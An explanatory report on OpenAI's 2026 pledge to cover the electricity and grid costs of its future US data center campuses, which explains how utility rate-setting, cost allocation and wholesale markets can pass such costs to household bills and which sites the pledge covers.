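# OpenAI's pledge to pay the full electricity and grid costs of its US data centers

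## How do the costs of a data center reach household electricity bills?

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI published a National Community Compact, a set of commitments to the places where it builds data centers. It promised to pay the full cost of the electricity its future US campuses use and of the infrastructure that serves them. It also promised to provide financial assurances before major spending begins, so that other customers do not have to pay if a project falls through. The promise applies to campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). OpenAI announced the Compact in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. In an accompanying policy paper, it asked governments to hold other developers to similar rules.

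Two days earlier, on the day of the midterm elections, voters in 25 localities passed about 28 measures against data centers, according to Gioino (2026) in *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*. The article also cites a poll in which more than 70% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near them, with rising power prices as the top reason. OpenAI told Gioino that the Compact had been months in the making. Google promised on the same day as OpenAI to cover the electricity costs of a planned site in Wyoming, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in February, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*.

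Households can end up paying for data centers because utilities pool most of their costs and recover them from everyone they serve. How much of a data center's cost enters the pool, and who pays for it, depends on rules that mostly predate computers.

A data center campus, meaning the site with its buildings and power equipment, can draw a gigawatt, or a billion watts. If it drew that much all year, it would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. The average American home bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours in 2022, according to the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) page *How much electricity does an American home use?* (2024). The campus would therefore use as much electricity as about 812,000 homes. This is an upper figure because real campuses do not run at full power every hour.

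In *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), a policy paper on infrastructure, OpenAI wrote that a gigawatt is roughly enough for a small American city and put the capacity of all US power plants at 1,251 gigawatts. A one-gigawatt campus is less than a thousandth of that total, but its whole load falls on one utility in one place. OpenAI plans a campus in Effingham County, Georgia, which has 14,000 schoolchildren. EconoTimes reports that the utility may cut deliveries to the campus by up to one gigawatt when demand is high.

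### What a utility may charge, and who decides

A utility delivers electricity over the local wires. Building two competing sets of poles down the same street would waste money, so states generally give one utility a monopoly and regulate its prices. *Electricity Regulation in the US* (Lazar, 2016), a guide for new regulators, estimates that utilities with private shareholders serve about three-quarters of the population. Cities, cooperatives and public districts run most of the others, and in most states these utilities set their own rates.

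A state utility commission regulates the shareholder-owned utilities in its state. It usually has three to seven members, who are appointed by the governor in most states and elected by voters in some. The commission decides how much revenue a utility may collect, how to divide that amount among different kinds of customers, and what prices to set to raise it. It also reviews the utility's large investments and long-term plans. However, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) governs wholesale power sales and sets the rates for most high-voltage transmission, so part of a household's bill depends on federal decisions that a state commission cannot change.

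A utility that wants to raise its prices opens a rate case, which resembles a lawsuit. The utility files written testimony and its accounts for a "test year", either a recent twelve months adjusted for known changes or a forecast of a future year. Other parties then demand documents and file their own evidence. These parties include the commission's staff, groups such as industrial customers or environmental organizations, and in most states a consumer advocate, which is a public office that represents customers. Witnesses answer questions under oath. If the parties don't settle, the hearing process takes six to twelve months and ends with an order that any party may appeal to the courts.

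The parties often settle, which saves time but can make the result hard to interpret. Lazar describes "black box" settlements, in which the outcome is clear but the trade-offs behind it are not. The record may then not show whether a data center paid its share.

The main thing at stake in a rate case is the revenue requirement, the total that the utility may set out to collect in a year. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a training text from the national association of utility commissioners, has the formula in symbols. In words it is:

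revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

Customers repay operating costs, such as fuel, wages and repairs, with no markup. Depreciation is the part of each past investment that the utility writes off this year. The rate base is the utility's investment in plants, lines and other equipment, minus the depreciation so far. The utility may earn a return on the rate base, a percentage that the commission sets to cover interest to lenders and profit to shareholders. The commission does not guarantee that the utility will earn this return.

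Suppose a utility spends $400 million on a power plant, writes it off evenly over 40 years, and is allowed to earn 10% a year on the amount still in the rate base. In the first year customers owe $40 million in return and $10 million in depreciation, before any fuel, wages or taxes. By the 21st year half of the cost has left the rate base, and the return has dropped to $20 million. Over the 40 years customers pay back the $400 million plus $820 million in return. So if a utility builds a plant for a new customer, somebody will be paying for it for decades, possibly long after that customer has gone.

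Under this formula, a utility earns the same profit on what it builds whichever customers supply the money. NARUC says that utilities focus more on the total to be collected than on how the commission divides it among customers. Customers are therefore left to dispute the division among themselves. An industrial company can send its own lawyers and expert witnesses, while a household mostly relies on the consumer advocate and the commission's staff.

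### Dividing the total among customers

Commissions sort customers into classes, typically residential, commercial and industrial. To divide the revenue requirement among them, the utility first separates its costs by function: generating power, moving it over long distances, distributing it locally, and billing. It then classifies each cost by whether it grows with the energy customers use over the year, their demand (how much power they draw at one time), or the number of customers. Finally, it assigns each cost to the classes that cause it. For instance, it might divide a cost that grows with peak demand according to each class's share of the peak.

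If one class of customers pays less of a utility's total costs, the others must pay more. In NARUC's example, a commission that assigns 30% of the total to homes and 40% to commercial customers leaves 30% for industry, so an error in one class's share changes what the others pay.

Customer classes pay quite different prices. In Georgia in 2024, homes paid an average of 14.08 cents per kilowatt-hour, commercial customers 10.87 cents and industrial customers 7.21 cents, according to EIA's *Electric Power Annual* (2025). The gap does not prove that homes subsidize factories, because a very large customer can take power straight from high-voltage lines and needs little of the network that runs down residential streets, which makes it cheaper to serve per unit. But the gap does show how much money depends on the way costs are divided among the classes. Lazar remarks that economic theory offers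 little guidance on dividing costs that several services share, and that a commission has to use its judgment and sense of fairness.

Utilities can add some costs to bills between rate cases by using riders. A rider is a separate charge for one kind of cost, such as fuel, that the utility can adjust as the cost changes. Riders spare customers a sudden increase after years of frozen rates. They also weaken the utility's incentive to limit spending, as NARUC points out, because the utility is almost certain to recover the money.

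### Georgia's power plants and Ohio's power market

The utility described so far owns everything from the power plant to the meter. This is roughly the case in Georgia, where Georgia Power generates, transmits and delivers electricity, though such a utility may also buy some power from others. When demand outgrows supply, the utility can propose a new plant. If the state commission agrees, the plant goes into the rate base and customers pay for it under the formula above.

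Ohio is one of the states that separated power generation from delivery. In most of those states, utilities kept the wires but sold their power plants or moved them into separate companies. An Ohio household pays its utility for delivery and gets its power from a supplier it has chosen or, if it hasn't chosen one, from a default service. Suppliers depend on a regional wholesale market, which PJM runs under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). A rate case for a wires-only utility covers distribution, billing and customer service, but does not set the price of generation.

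Because of this difference, a gigawatt data center creates somewhat different risks for households in Georgia and Ohio. If a new plant in Georgia turns out to be unnecessary, its cost may already be in the rate base, which customers pay for. In the Ohio market, the owners of a private plant would bear that loss, and no commission has to compensate them. But Ohio households have less protection when power is scarce, because the market price rises and the state commission cannot hold it down.

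### Five routes to other people's bills

Put together, these rules leave five ways for the costs of a campus to reach customers who have nothing to do with it.

1. The campus's own connection. A campus needs a line from the grid and usually its own substation, a yard of equipment that changes the voltage. If the customer pays for these up front, regulators usually keep them out of the rate base, and nobody else pays a return on them. If the utility pays, the equipment goes into the rate base and its cost can spread to everyone. This is the easiest of the costs to trace, because the equipment serves a single customer.

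2. Network upgrades. A very large load can also strain shared lines and substations, some of them a long way from the site, and the utility then has to strengthen them. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's promise extends to grid upgrades, including new overhead power lines. The difficulty is in deciding which upgrades count. A stronger shared line benefits everybody who uses it, and the utility might have needed it in ten years anyway, so there is a respectable case for charging everybody at least part of the cost. There is also an obvious temptation to overdo that case.

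3. New power plants. Where the utility owns the plants, as in Georgia, a big customer can push it into building more of them. The new plants join the old ones in the rate base, and unless the commission separates them out, all customers share the cost. Some commissions even let a utility earn a return on a plant during construction, so that customers start paying before it produces anything. Microsoft has more or less conceded that ordinary rates can work this way. In January 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026), it said it would ask utilities and regulators to set rates for its AI data centers that fully cover new generation, transmission and grid upgrades, instead of spreading those costs across residential customers.

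4. Higher market prices. In a regional market like Ohio's, the operator generally accepts the cheapest offers of power first and works upward until it has enough. A large new buyer means that it has to accept more expensive offers, and the price can then rise for everyone who buys in that market, including households served by a different utility in a different state. Nobody sends the campus an invoice for this, so it can happen even if the campus pays every bill in full.

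5. Equipment left unpaid for when a project fails. A utility may build lines or plants for a customer who then never arrives, arrives at half the size, or leaves early. The unpaid remainder is a stranded cost. A commission may refuse to charge customers for equipment that is not "used and useful", in which case the utility's shareholders take the loss. But the utility can answer that it spent the money prudently, given what it knew then, and states differ on how far that argument goes. Projects do collapse: after voters in Hubbard, Ohio, approved a ban in November 2026, Gioino reports, the mayor declared a proposed 300-megawatt data center dead.

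### How a new customer can lower bills

A new campus can raise or lower other customers' bills. Much of a utility's spending, such as the cost of poles, control rooms and existing power plants, stays about the same when customers use a little more or less power. The price per kilowatt-hour is roughly the revenue requirement divided by the amount of power sold. The price therefore falls for everybody if a campus adds a lot to sales and only a little to costs, but it rises if the utility has to build expensive new equipment for the campus and the campus pays less than that equipment costs.

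On its page *Stargate Community*, named after its program of very large data centers, OpenAI argues that a project in Michigan can benefit other customers of the utility DTE Energy because it will contribute its share of the grid's fixed costs. The company writes that its partners Oracle and Related Digital are working with DTE to supply the site from existing resources and a new battery that the project pays for. This is the developer's own account, and it claims only that customers "can" benefit. Sharing fixed costs with a large new customer can indeed lower other customers' bills, but this depends on the utility having capacity to spare. A system that can supply one large campus without new power plants may not be able to supply three, and the third could raise bills.

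When a utility gains a large customer between rate cases, it collects the extra revenue at existing prices. That revenue does not lower household bills until the commission next resets rates, unless a rider or special agreement passes the money on sooner.

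## What did OpenAI promise, and which sites does it cover?

OpenAI's energy promises in the National Community Compact address most of the five ways a campus's costs can reach other customers. However, press accounts of the Compact mention no promise about the higher market prices that a large new buyer can cause. The promises also cover only future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, which excludes most of the data center sites it has announced.

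### The energy clauses

OpenAI's promise to pay the full cost of its electricity goes beyond paying its bills only if those bills don't cover the cost of serving its data centers. The price that a commission approves for a whole class of customers may be too low to cover the cost of serving a gigawatt campus. OpenAI would then have to ask the commission for a higher price, as Microsoft said in January that it would do for its own data centers, or make up the difference in some other way.

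Journalists word the infrastructure clause differently, which affects how much the pledge is worth. EconoTimes refers to "related infrastructure" and Gioino to "grid infrastructure". *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026) refers to "additional infrastructure needed to serve its sites". The grid usually means lines and substations, so a promise about grid infrastructure would cover the campus's own connection and upgrades to shared lines, but perhaps not a new power plant, which can cost far more than either. "Additional" infrastructure would include a plant that the utility builds because of the campus, but not a share of the plants and lines that already exist. OpenAI was more specific in its January plan for its Stargate sites, which listed "incremental generation and grid upgrades" among the things the company might fund.

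OpenAI promises financial assurances for projects that it delays, reduces or cancels. A financial assurance is cash, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee that the utility can draw on if the customer does not pay. OpenAI says it will provide this before major spending begins. A utility may order transformers and start work on a line long before a campus uses any power, so other customers are exposed to those costs until the security is in place. It is unclear whether "major spending" means the utility's spending or OpenAI's own. A guarantee also protects customers only up to its limit, and neither EconoTimes nor Fortune reports an amount.

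OpenAI will also publish each site's electricity use and report on its progress every year. This helps grid planners, but it does not show who paid for what. To work that out, residents would also need to know the price of the electricity, the cost of the equipment the utility added, and how much of that equipment cost OpenAI covered. OpenAI has made a similar promise for its project in Pike County, Ohio, where it says its annual report will cover local hiring, community investment, water and "project-related energy use". The list does not mention energy costs.

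Each future campus that OpenAI owns and operates will also get a local compact, a separate set of commitments for that site. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI will involve residents while it can still change the project's plans, and will provide a local contact for as long as the campus exists. A compact could in principle contain detailed terms on electricity, but the people who live near a campus are only a small part of its utility's customers. Sataua reports that OpenAI says it has committed $80 million in Effingham County, Georgia, beyond its tax payments, including a $4.8 million grant for free school meals. A household in Atlanta gets none of this, but it buys power from the same utility, Georgia Power, and could end up sharing the campus's costs.

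The remaining promises are a water plan for each campus, with a preference for cooling systems that reuse their water; independent noise studies; published job forecasts; work with unions and training providers; and an end to most nondisclosure agreements with public officials. The last promise has some bearing on electricity because OpenAI keeps an exception for trade secrets and "competitively sensitive information", and a company could easily argue that this exception covers the price in its power contract.

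### The Compute Campus Policy Blueprint

OpenAI argues in its Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, a policy paper that accompanied the Compact, that voluntary commitments need the support of federal, state and local rules. It asks state utility commissions to require financial assurances from large electricity customers. It also proposes industry-wide public reporting on water, energy, noise and hiring, and limits on nondisclosure agreements similar to those it set for itself. When a government grants a developer tax breaks, OpenAI wants the terms to be public, the commitments to be measurable, and the government to be able to recover the money if the developer falls short.

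Some of the other proposals would help OpenAI build. It asks for easier grid connections for campuses that can safely cut their electricity use when power is scarce. It also wants Congress to speed up transmission upgrades and restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity.

Those incentives are slightly at odds with a promise to pay the full cost of electricity, because a tax credit for a new solar farm moves part of its cost to taxpayers, who are largely the same people as the utility's customers. Such a credit can also make power cheaper for everyone else on the grid, and other companies would benefit from it too. But a household would have to look at its taxes as well as its electricity bill to know what a campus costs it.

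The Blueprint could matter most at sites the Compact does not cover. OpenAI wants the proposed rules to protect residents regardless of who builds a campus, so a state that adopted them would bind OpenAI's partners too. It would also bind competitors that have promised nothing, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to want the rules. Each rule remains a request until a legislature, commission or other public body acts on it.

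### Paying costs and keeping bills down

In its January plan, *Stargate Community*, OpenAI committed to pay its own way on energy "so that our operations don't increase your electricity prices". That promise is about other people's bills, while the Compact, as the press describes it, is about what OpenAI itself pays, so OpenAI could keep either promise and still break the other.

A data center campus can pay the full cost of its own electricity and still raise other people's prices. Suppose a region's households and businesses buy 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year in a wholesale market at 5 cents each, for a total of $5 billion. A new campus then buys another 8 billion a year, and pays for its substation and every grid upgrade. To meet the extra demand, the market operator has to accept more expensive offers of power, and the price rises to 5.5 cents. The campus pays the full market price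 for its electricity, $440 million, but everybody else now pays $5.5 billion, which is $500 million more than before.

Conversely, if natural gas gets cheaper in the year a campus opens, household bills may fall even though the campus pays less than it costs to serve.

A promise about bills protects households more than a promise about payments, because it applies however the costs reach them. It is also much harder to check. Bills change with fuel prices, storm repairs and interest rates, so someone has to estimate what they would have been without the campus, and the company and its critics will probably make different estimates. A regulator can check payments by comparing contracts and invoices with the utility's costs. A company also has a fair reason to prefer the narrower promise about payments, since OpenAI can control what it pays but not a regional market price.

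The January wording was less firm than it first appears, partly because "so that" can describe a purpose as well as a guarantee. OpenAI said it would tailor the commitment to each region, and that this could range from having the project fully fund new power and storage to paying for new generation and transmission. Its examples of what it might do were funding upgrades, planning openly with utilities and cutting consumption at times of strain, but it did not commit to all of them at every site. In Michigan, it described the power arrangement as "designed to help ensure" that there is no impact on the supply or rates of the utility's existing customers, which is weaker than promising no impact.

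On 7 August, OpenAI (2026) used different wording in a letter to Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who had set out standards for new data centers. Uday Ruddarraju, the company's chief technology officer for compute, promised to structure "OpenAI-developed projects" so that "project-driven infrastructure costs are fully funded" and do not shift onto residential or small-business customers. The letter names only those two groups, so a factory or a school district could not rely on it. The commitment is also for infrastructure costs, although Ruddarraju's second paragraph refers more broadly to "the costs of our projects". The phrase "fully funded" does not specify who provides the funds.

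Ruddarraju promised less on new power plants than the January plan did. OpenAI would work with utilities, its partners and ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, to "support" the energy resources that its growth needs. That could mean paying for a power plant, contracting to buy its output, or arguing for it at a hearing. The company had good reason to want Governor Abbott's goodwill because, according to Gioino, he paused new grid connections for data centers that same month.

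In a statement in the Highland County Press, OpenAI offers to pay the "project-specific energy and infrastructure costs" of its campus in Pike County, Ohio. That clearly covers the campus's own substation, but it may not cover a stronger transmission line that the campus shares with three towns.

OpenAI describes the Compact as the next step in work it began in January, so it has presumably not withdrawn its earlier promise about electricity prices. People near a Stargate site that the Compact does not cover would have to rely on that promise, or on whatever OpenAI's partners and the state commission have arranged.

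### Which campuses the Compact covers

The Compact applies only to future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates. This excludes the site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI already trains and runs models. It also excludes buildings that OpenAI rents from a developer and sites where a cloud company such as Oracle or Microsoft runs the machines.

Some news reports omitted these limits. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* says OpenAI will pay for all electricity and grid upgrades at "its US data centres". The Compact almost certainly doesn't cover the data center that Oracle and the developer Related Digital are building for OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan, but a resident there could reasonably conclude from the article that it does.

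The limits exclude so much because OpenAI has mostly relied on other companies to build its data centers. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI cites its commitment to secure 10 gigawatts of US capacity by 2029 and describes building with partners. A company can secure capacity without owning any of it. In a common arrangement, a developer owns the land and building, a cloud company leases the space and fills it with computers, and an AI company pays for the computing. The utility's customer is then the developer or the cloud company, and the AI company may have no contract with the utility.

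The table below lists nine US sites. The partners and power arrangements for the seven in Texas, New Mexico, Michigan and Wisconsin come from OpenAI's *Stargate Community* page, which describes the power supply at only three of them. The partners named there are not necessarily the legal owners. The last column applies the Compact's three conditions to what OpenAI has said about each site.

| Site | Who builds or runs it with OpenAI | Power supply | Does the Compact apply? |
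|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | Not described | No, the site already operates |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | Not described | Very unlikely, a partner's site |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | New generation and storage from SB Energy for most of the power | Doubtful, a joint project from before the Compact |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | Not described | Very unlikely, a partner's site |
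| Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle and Related Digital | DTE Energy, with a battery that the project pays for | Very unlikely, a partner's site |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle and Vantage | WEC Energy Group, under a dedicated rate | Very unlikely, a partner's site |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | Microsoft | Not described | No, Microsoft's own pledge applies |
| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI leads the project | Georgia Power | Yes, if OpenAI owns and operates it |
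| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | Not described | Only if OpenAI becomes owner and operator |

Effingham County is the best candidate. Data Centre Magazine's *OpenAI*, a profile of the project, puts the planned campus at 3.2 gigawatts. OpenAI has its own agreement with Georgia Power there, which it would not need if it were only buying computing from another company. OpenAI's 2 November announcement, *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, also uses Georgia as the model for reducing demand at "our future campuses" when the grid is under strain. So the company evidently regards Effingham as a future campus, even though it announced the project before the Compact.

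Even when OpenAI leads a project, it may not own the campus. Large campuses are expensive, and a company that wants its money back early can sell a finished building to investors and rent it from them. If OpenAI did this, on a literal reading the Compact would no longer apply, although the utility's equipment and its cost would be the same. A local compact could cover this case by binding any later owner.

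OpenAI's agreement in Pike County is for far more power, about 8 gigawatts-IT, which counts power for the computers but not for cooling and other uses. If the computers ran at full power all year, they would use as much electricity as about 6.5 million average American homes. That is an upper figure, and OpenAI says the full data center will not be built all at once. Part of the land is a former federal uranium enrichment plant, which the Department of Energy still controls. OpenAI writes that SB Energy, which develops energy projects and data centers, is developing the site. By that description, OpenAI will be the main user of a campus that another company develops, so its largest project in the table may fall outside its own Compact.

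Pike County residents may still get something similar. OpenAI plans an Ohio Community Compact, which it says will turn its principles into "specific, public measures". If the compact includes the financial assurances and a clear promise to pay for network upgrades, it will matter little to residents whether the national pledge applies there.

OpenAI and SB Energy are developing a campus together in Milam County. The site could count as one of the "OpenAI-developed projects" in the Texas letter but fail the Compact's ownership test. Geman (2026) reports in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* that the Grid Protectors Program covers campuses that OpenAI "directly develops". A campus can therefore qualify for one of these promises and not another, depending on whether OpenAI develops, owns or runs it.

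The Compact's narrow scope is defensible, but it is at least partly a choice. OpenAI cannot sign a utility contract for a site that belongs to another company, and a promise about that company's payments would be worth little. But many of these campuses exist because of OpenAI's demand, so it could make the payment of power costs a condition of its own contracts with developers. In January it made its commitment for all of its Stargate plans and cited its partners' arrangements as early examples. In Wisconsin, for instance, it said that the developers were covering all of the investment in power infrastructure.

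### Two days after the midterms

OpenAI published the Compact on the Thursday after the midterm elections. In those elections, voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local measures on data centers across ten states, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia that Sataua cites. Gioino's figure of about 28 successful measures is from Wednesday morning, before the count was complete.

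Some of the measures were bans, and others set conditions on development. In Sunbury, Ohio, where Amazon had proposed a $2 billion campus, 79% of voters chose to ban data centers above 25 megawatts. A one-gigawatt campus is 40 times that size. In Grove City, Ohio, 55% voted to require a public vote on any project above certain limits, including 20 megawatts of power. In Perry, Ohio, 87% voted to make large developers post financial guarantees if they want tax breaks. OpenAI offered much the same safeguard two days later. Gioino reads the results as a demand for better terms more than an attempt to stop construction. He compares what OpenAI now needs to a mining company's "social license", the continuing consent of its neighbors, which a zoning board can't grant.

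In *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*, Moon (2026) reports, as Gioino does, OpenAI's claim that the pledges predate the vote. The record supports this for the content of the pledges. OpenAI had promised to pay its own way in January and again in August, and it announced the Grid Protectors Program the day before the vote. It told Fortune that the Compact puts in writing, for the first time, a number of pledges it had already made. That isn't quite right for the promise to pay for energy, which OpenAI had already put in writing on its website and in the letter to Abbott.

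OpenAI's public tone changed that week. On 2 November, *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a memo in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, warned that a data center moratorium could become "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq". Three days later he wrote on LinkedIn that voters had made their concerns clear and that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action". He also acknowledged that data centers had come to stand for wider worries about affordability, corporate power and communities' control over their future. OpenAI could have spent months preparing the pledge and still chosen to publish it in the week of an election defeat.

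Some early criticism was about the name "compute campus", which OpenAI now uses for its data centers. OpenAI argues that the term reflects the sites' wider economic role, because regular hardware upgrades create lasting work for skilled employees and local suppliers. Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, told Sataua that "you can't rename your way out of a problem" and that people associate a campus with a university. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, expected the term to confuse residents at first but not to change their minds. He expected them to still see "a big ugly thing" that uses water and "drives up my energy costs".

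Adamson and Steinhauser discussed only the name, not the promise to pay. Adamson added that a new name works best when it follows an improvement in the product. For a data center's neighbors, one such improvement would be a campus that had run for several years without adding to their electricity bills. OpenAI does not yet have one built under the Compact.

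## What counts as the full cost of serving a data center?

A promise to pay the full cost of serving a data center doesn't specify an amount, because regulators can calculate that cost in several defensible ways. For the same campus, one method may produce a figure more than twice as high as another. In the Energy Institute Blog post *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026), the economist Severin Borenstein argues that "pay your own way" is not a simple solution. He writes that federal regulators, grid operators, industry and researchers have spent much of the past year trying to work out how to protect existing customers from data centers' growing demand.

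OpenAI's policy paper calls on lawmakers to require data center developers to cover their electricity costs, Deutscher reports. If legislatures do so, the definition of those costs will matter even more, because each legislature will have to decide which costs to include or leave that to the state utility commission.

### Embedded cost and incremental cost

The embedded cost of electricity is the average cost of the whole existing system, shared among all its customers. The incremental cost is the extra cost of serving one new customer. The two can differ greatly because a utility's plants vary widely in age. Customers may have almost paid off a plant from the 1980s, while a new plant enters the rate base at its full price.

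Suppose a utility's customers need 10 gigawatts at the moment of highest demand, and its power plants cost $100 a year for each kilowatt of that demand, excluding fuel. Ten gigawatts is 10 million kilowatts, so the customers pay $1 billion a year. A data center campus then needs another 1 gigawatt. The existing plants can't supply it, and new ones cost $250 a year per kilowatt, or $250 million a year.

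The utility now has to collect $1.25 billion for 11 gigawatts. If it charges everyone the new average, the price rises to $113.6 per kilowatt. The campus pays its bill in full at the same price as everyone else, but that comes to about $114 million, less than half of what its plants cost. The other customers pay about $136 million a year more than before for the same amount of power.

If the campus pays the incremental cost instead, it owes the whole $250 million and the other customers pay nothing more.

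Average pricing looks much better for other customers when the utility already has a gigawatt to spare. The utility needs no new plant, so its total cost stays at $1 billion and the average price falls to $90.9. The other customers save about $91 million a year. Under strict incremental pricing, the campus would pay nothing for capacity because it adds no cost, and the other customers would save nothing.

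| Situation | Price for the campus | Campus pays per year | Change for other customers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plant needed | Average cost | $114 million | $136 million more |
| New plant needed | Incremental cost | $250 million | None |
| Spare capacity | Average cost | $91 million | $91 million less |
| Spare capacity | Incremental cost | Nothing | None |

In this example, average pricing raises other customers' bills if the new plant costs more than the old average of $100 per kilowatt a year, and lowers them if it costs less.

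A commission could also charge the campus whichever of the two costs is higher. The campus would pay $250 million if the utility had to build and $91 million if it didn't. Other customers would never lose from the campus's arrival and would sometimes gain, so households should want this rule. A developer could reasonably complain that it gets the worse deal in both cases.

The press accounts of the National Community Compact don't make clear which method OpenAI means. OpenAI is a little clearer about its campus in Georgia, where it promises in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* to pay the full infrastructure and electric-service costs "required to serve it". That sounds like incremental cost. But the campus will also need Georgia Power's existing plants and lines, so the same words could be read as a promise to pay an average share of their cost.

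Even where average pricing should lower bills, customers save only if the commission uses up-to-date sales figures. Burgess (2026) argues in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* that some utilities combine updated costs with older, lower sales to lock in higher rates. In the example with spare capacity, a utility that divided its $1 billion by the old 10 gigawatts would keep the price at $100. It would collect $1.1 billion once the campus was connected, and the other customers would save nothing.

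### Is it fair to charge newcomers more?

The case for average pricing starts from the principle that two customers who take the same service from the same system should pay the same price, whichever came first. Utilities have mostly handled growth this way. When a suburb adds 50,000 homes, the utility doesn't bill the new residents separately for a power plant.

There is also a good argument that the new campus isn't the only cause of the new plant. In the example, the utility has to build because total demand has reached 11 gigawatts. If an old steel mill closed and freed up a gigawatt, the utility would not need the plant, so the mill's demand is as much a cause as the campus's. The same reasoning applies to every customer who uses power at the peak.

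The unfairness is easier to see when everyone's demand is growing. Suppose that homes and factories add a gigawatt of demand in the same year as the campus, and the utility needs two gigawatts of new plant for $500 million a year. The campus pays $250 million for its half, or $250 per kilowatt. The other customers, who now use 11 gigawatts, pay the remaining $1.25 billion, or $113.6 per kilowatt. The new homes and factories add the same cost as the campus but pay less than half as much.

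Average cost also has the practical advantage that anyone can check it against the utility's accounts. Incremental cost depends on a forecast of what the utility would have built without the campus. That forecast usually comes from the utility, which earns a return on whatever it builds. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends, first, better models of future infrastructure needs to avoid building too much.

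Its second recommendation is nevertheless that regulators make utilities charge large loads for the grid expansion those loads cause. Regulators seem to be moving in that direction. In its review of data center rules, the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE) lists as one national trend that large loads increasingly have to bear the incremental costs their demand imposes on the system.

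The main reply to the fairness argument is that one developer's decision to build a campus can add a tenth to a utility's demand, and the developer can change that decision. It can build somewhere with spare capacity, build a smaller campus, or bring its own batteries, but it has little reason to if it pays $114 for something that costs $250. A family buying an electric car can't choose among utilities, and working out how much the car adds to the system's costs would cost more than that amount.

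A campus is also a riskier customer than a suburb, because a single company can close it, whereas fifty thousand households will not all leave in the same year. Charging the campus more than the average can therefore make sense even if every kilowatt of peak demand contributes equally to the need for the new plant.

This reply justifies treating very large customers differently, but not treating data centers differently from an aluminum smelter of the same size. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes roughly this complaint about the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on data center costs that the House of Representatives passed in September by 417 votes to 3. In its *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado endorses the principle that customers of 100 megawatts or more should pay for the upgrades they require, and asks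 Congress to apply it to all of them. The bill may not change practice much. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners expects it to "largely reinforce" a shift that states have already begun, according to Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026).

Even if the rule applied to all large users, fifty factories of 20 megawatts each would still pay the average cost, though together they need as much new plant as the campus. Charging everyone the incremental cost would treat them all alike, but it would collect too much money. In the original example, 11 gigawatts at $250 per kilowatt comes to $2.75 billion, while the utility's costs are only $1.25 billion. The commission would have to hand back the other $1.5 billion, and the fairness dispute would then be about who gets the refund.

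Bargaining power also influences the choice. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), a paper from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, reports that technology companies have repeatedly told regulators that unfavorable rates could lead them to invest elsewhere. The researchers reviewed nearly 50 commission proceedings on data centers' rates and were left skeptical of utilities' claims that the costs stay off other customers' bills. They point to secret contracts as one way costs could shift to those customers. When a contract is secret, outsiders can't tell which definition of cost the parties used or whether the price covers it.

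### The campus's own line and everyone's line

Almost everyone agrees that the campus should pay for the wires that connect it to the grid, but there is disagreement over who should pay for network upgrades. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin 2026), a report on a deal between Google and the utility AES Indiana, cites an expert who explains why. Local projects are fairly easy to trace to one data center, but regional upgrades raise questions about who benefits and how to split the cost across jurisdictions.

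Take a $300 million transmission line that a utility builds when a campus arrives. The line can carry 3 gigawatts, and the campus will use one of them. The utility's planners expected to need the same line in ten years anyway. Here are three answers to what the campus owes:

- It owes $300 million, because the utility would not be building the line now without it.
- It owes $100 million, because it will use a third of the line.
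- It owes about $184 million, because it has only moved the spending forward by ten years. At a 10% return, the utility would need to set aside just $116 million today to have $300 million in ten years, and the campus pays the difference.

Each of these is a fair reading of "the cost of serving the campus", but the highest and lowest differ by $200 million for a single line. The last answer also depends heavily on the ten years. If the planners had never expected to need the line, the campus would owe its full cost.

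According to *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, customers in seven states of PJM, the regional power market that includes Ohio, are paying for $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades made to serve data centers between 2022 and 2024.

### Which year's cost?

A power plant also costs customers different amounts in different years. The $400 million plant in the earlier example, written off over 40 years at a 10% return, costs them $50 million in its first year and $30 million in its 21st, before fuel and other running costs. A utility could charge a campus those falling amounts or a level $40.9 million every year, which is worth the same to the utility over 40 years.

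The campus pays the full cost of the plant under either payment schedule, as long as it stays. Level payments start lower than falling ones, but they leave more for someone else to pay if the campus leaves early. If it leaves after 15 years, the utility still has to recover $250 million of its investment under the falling payments and about $371 million under the level ones.

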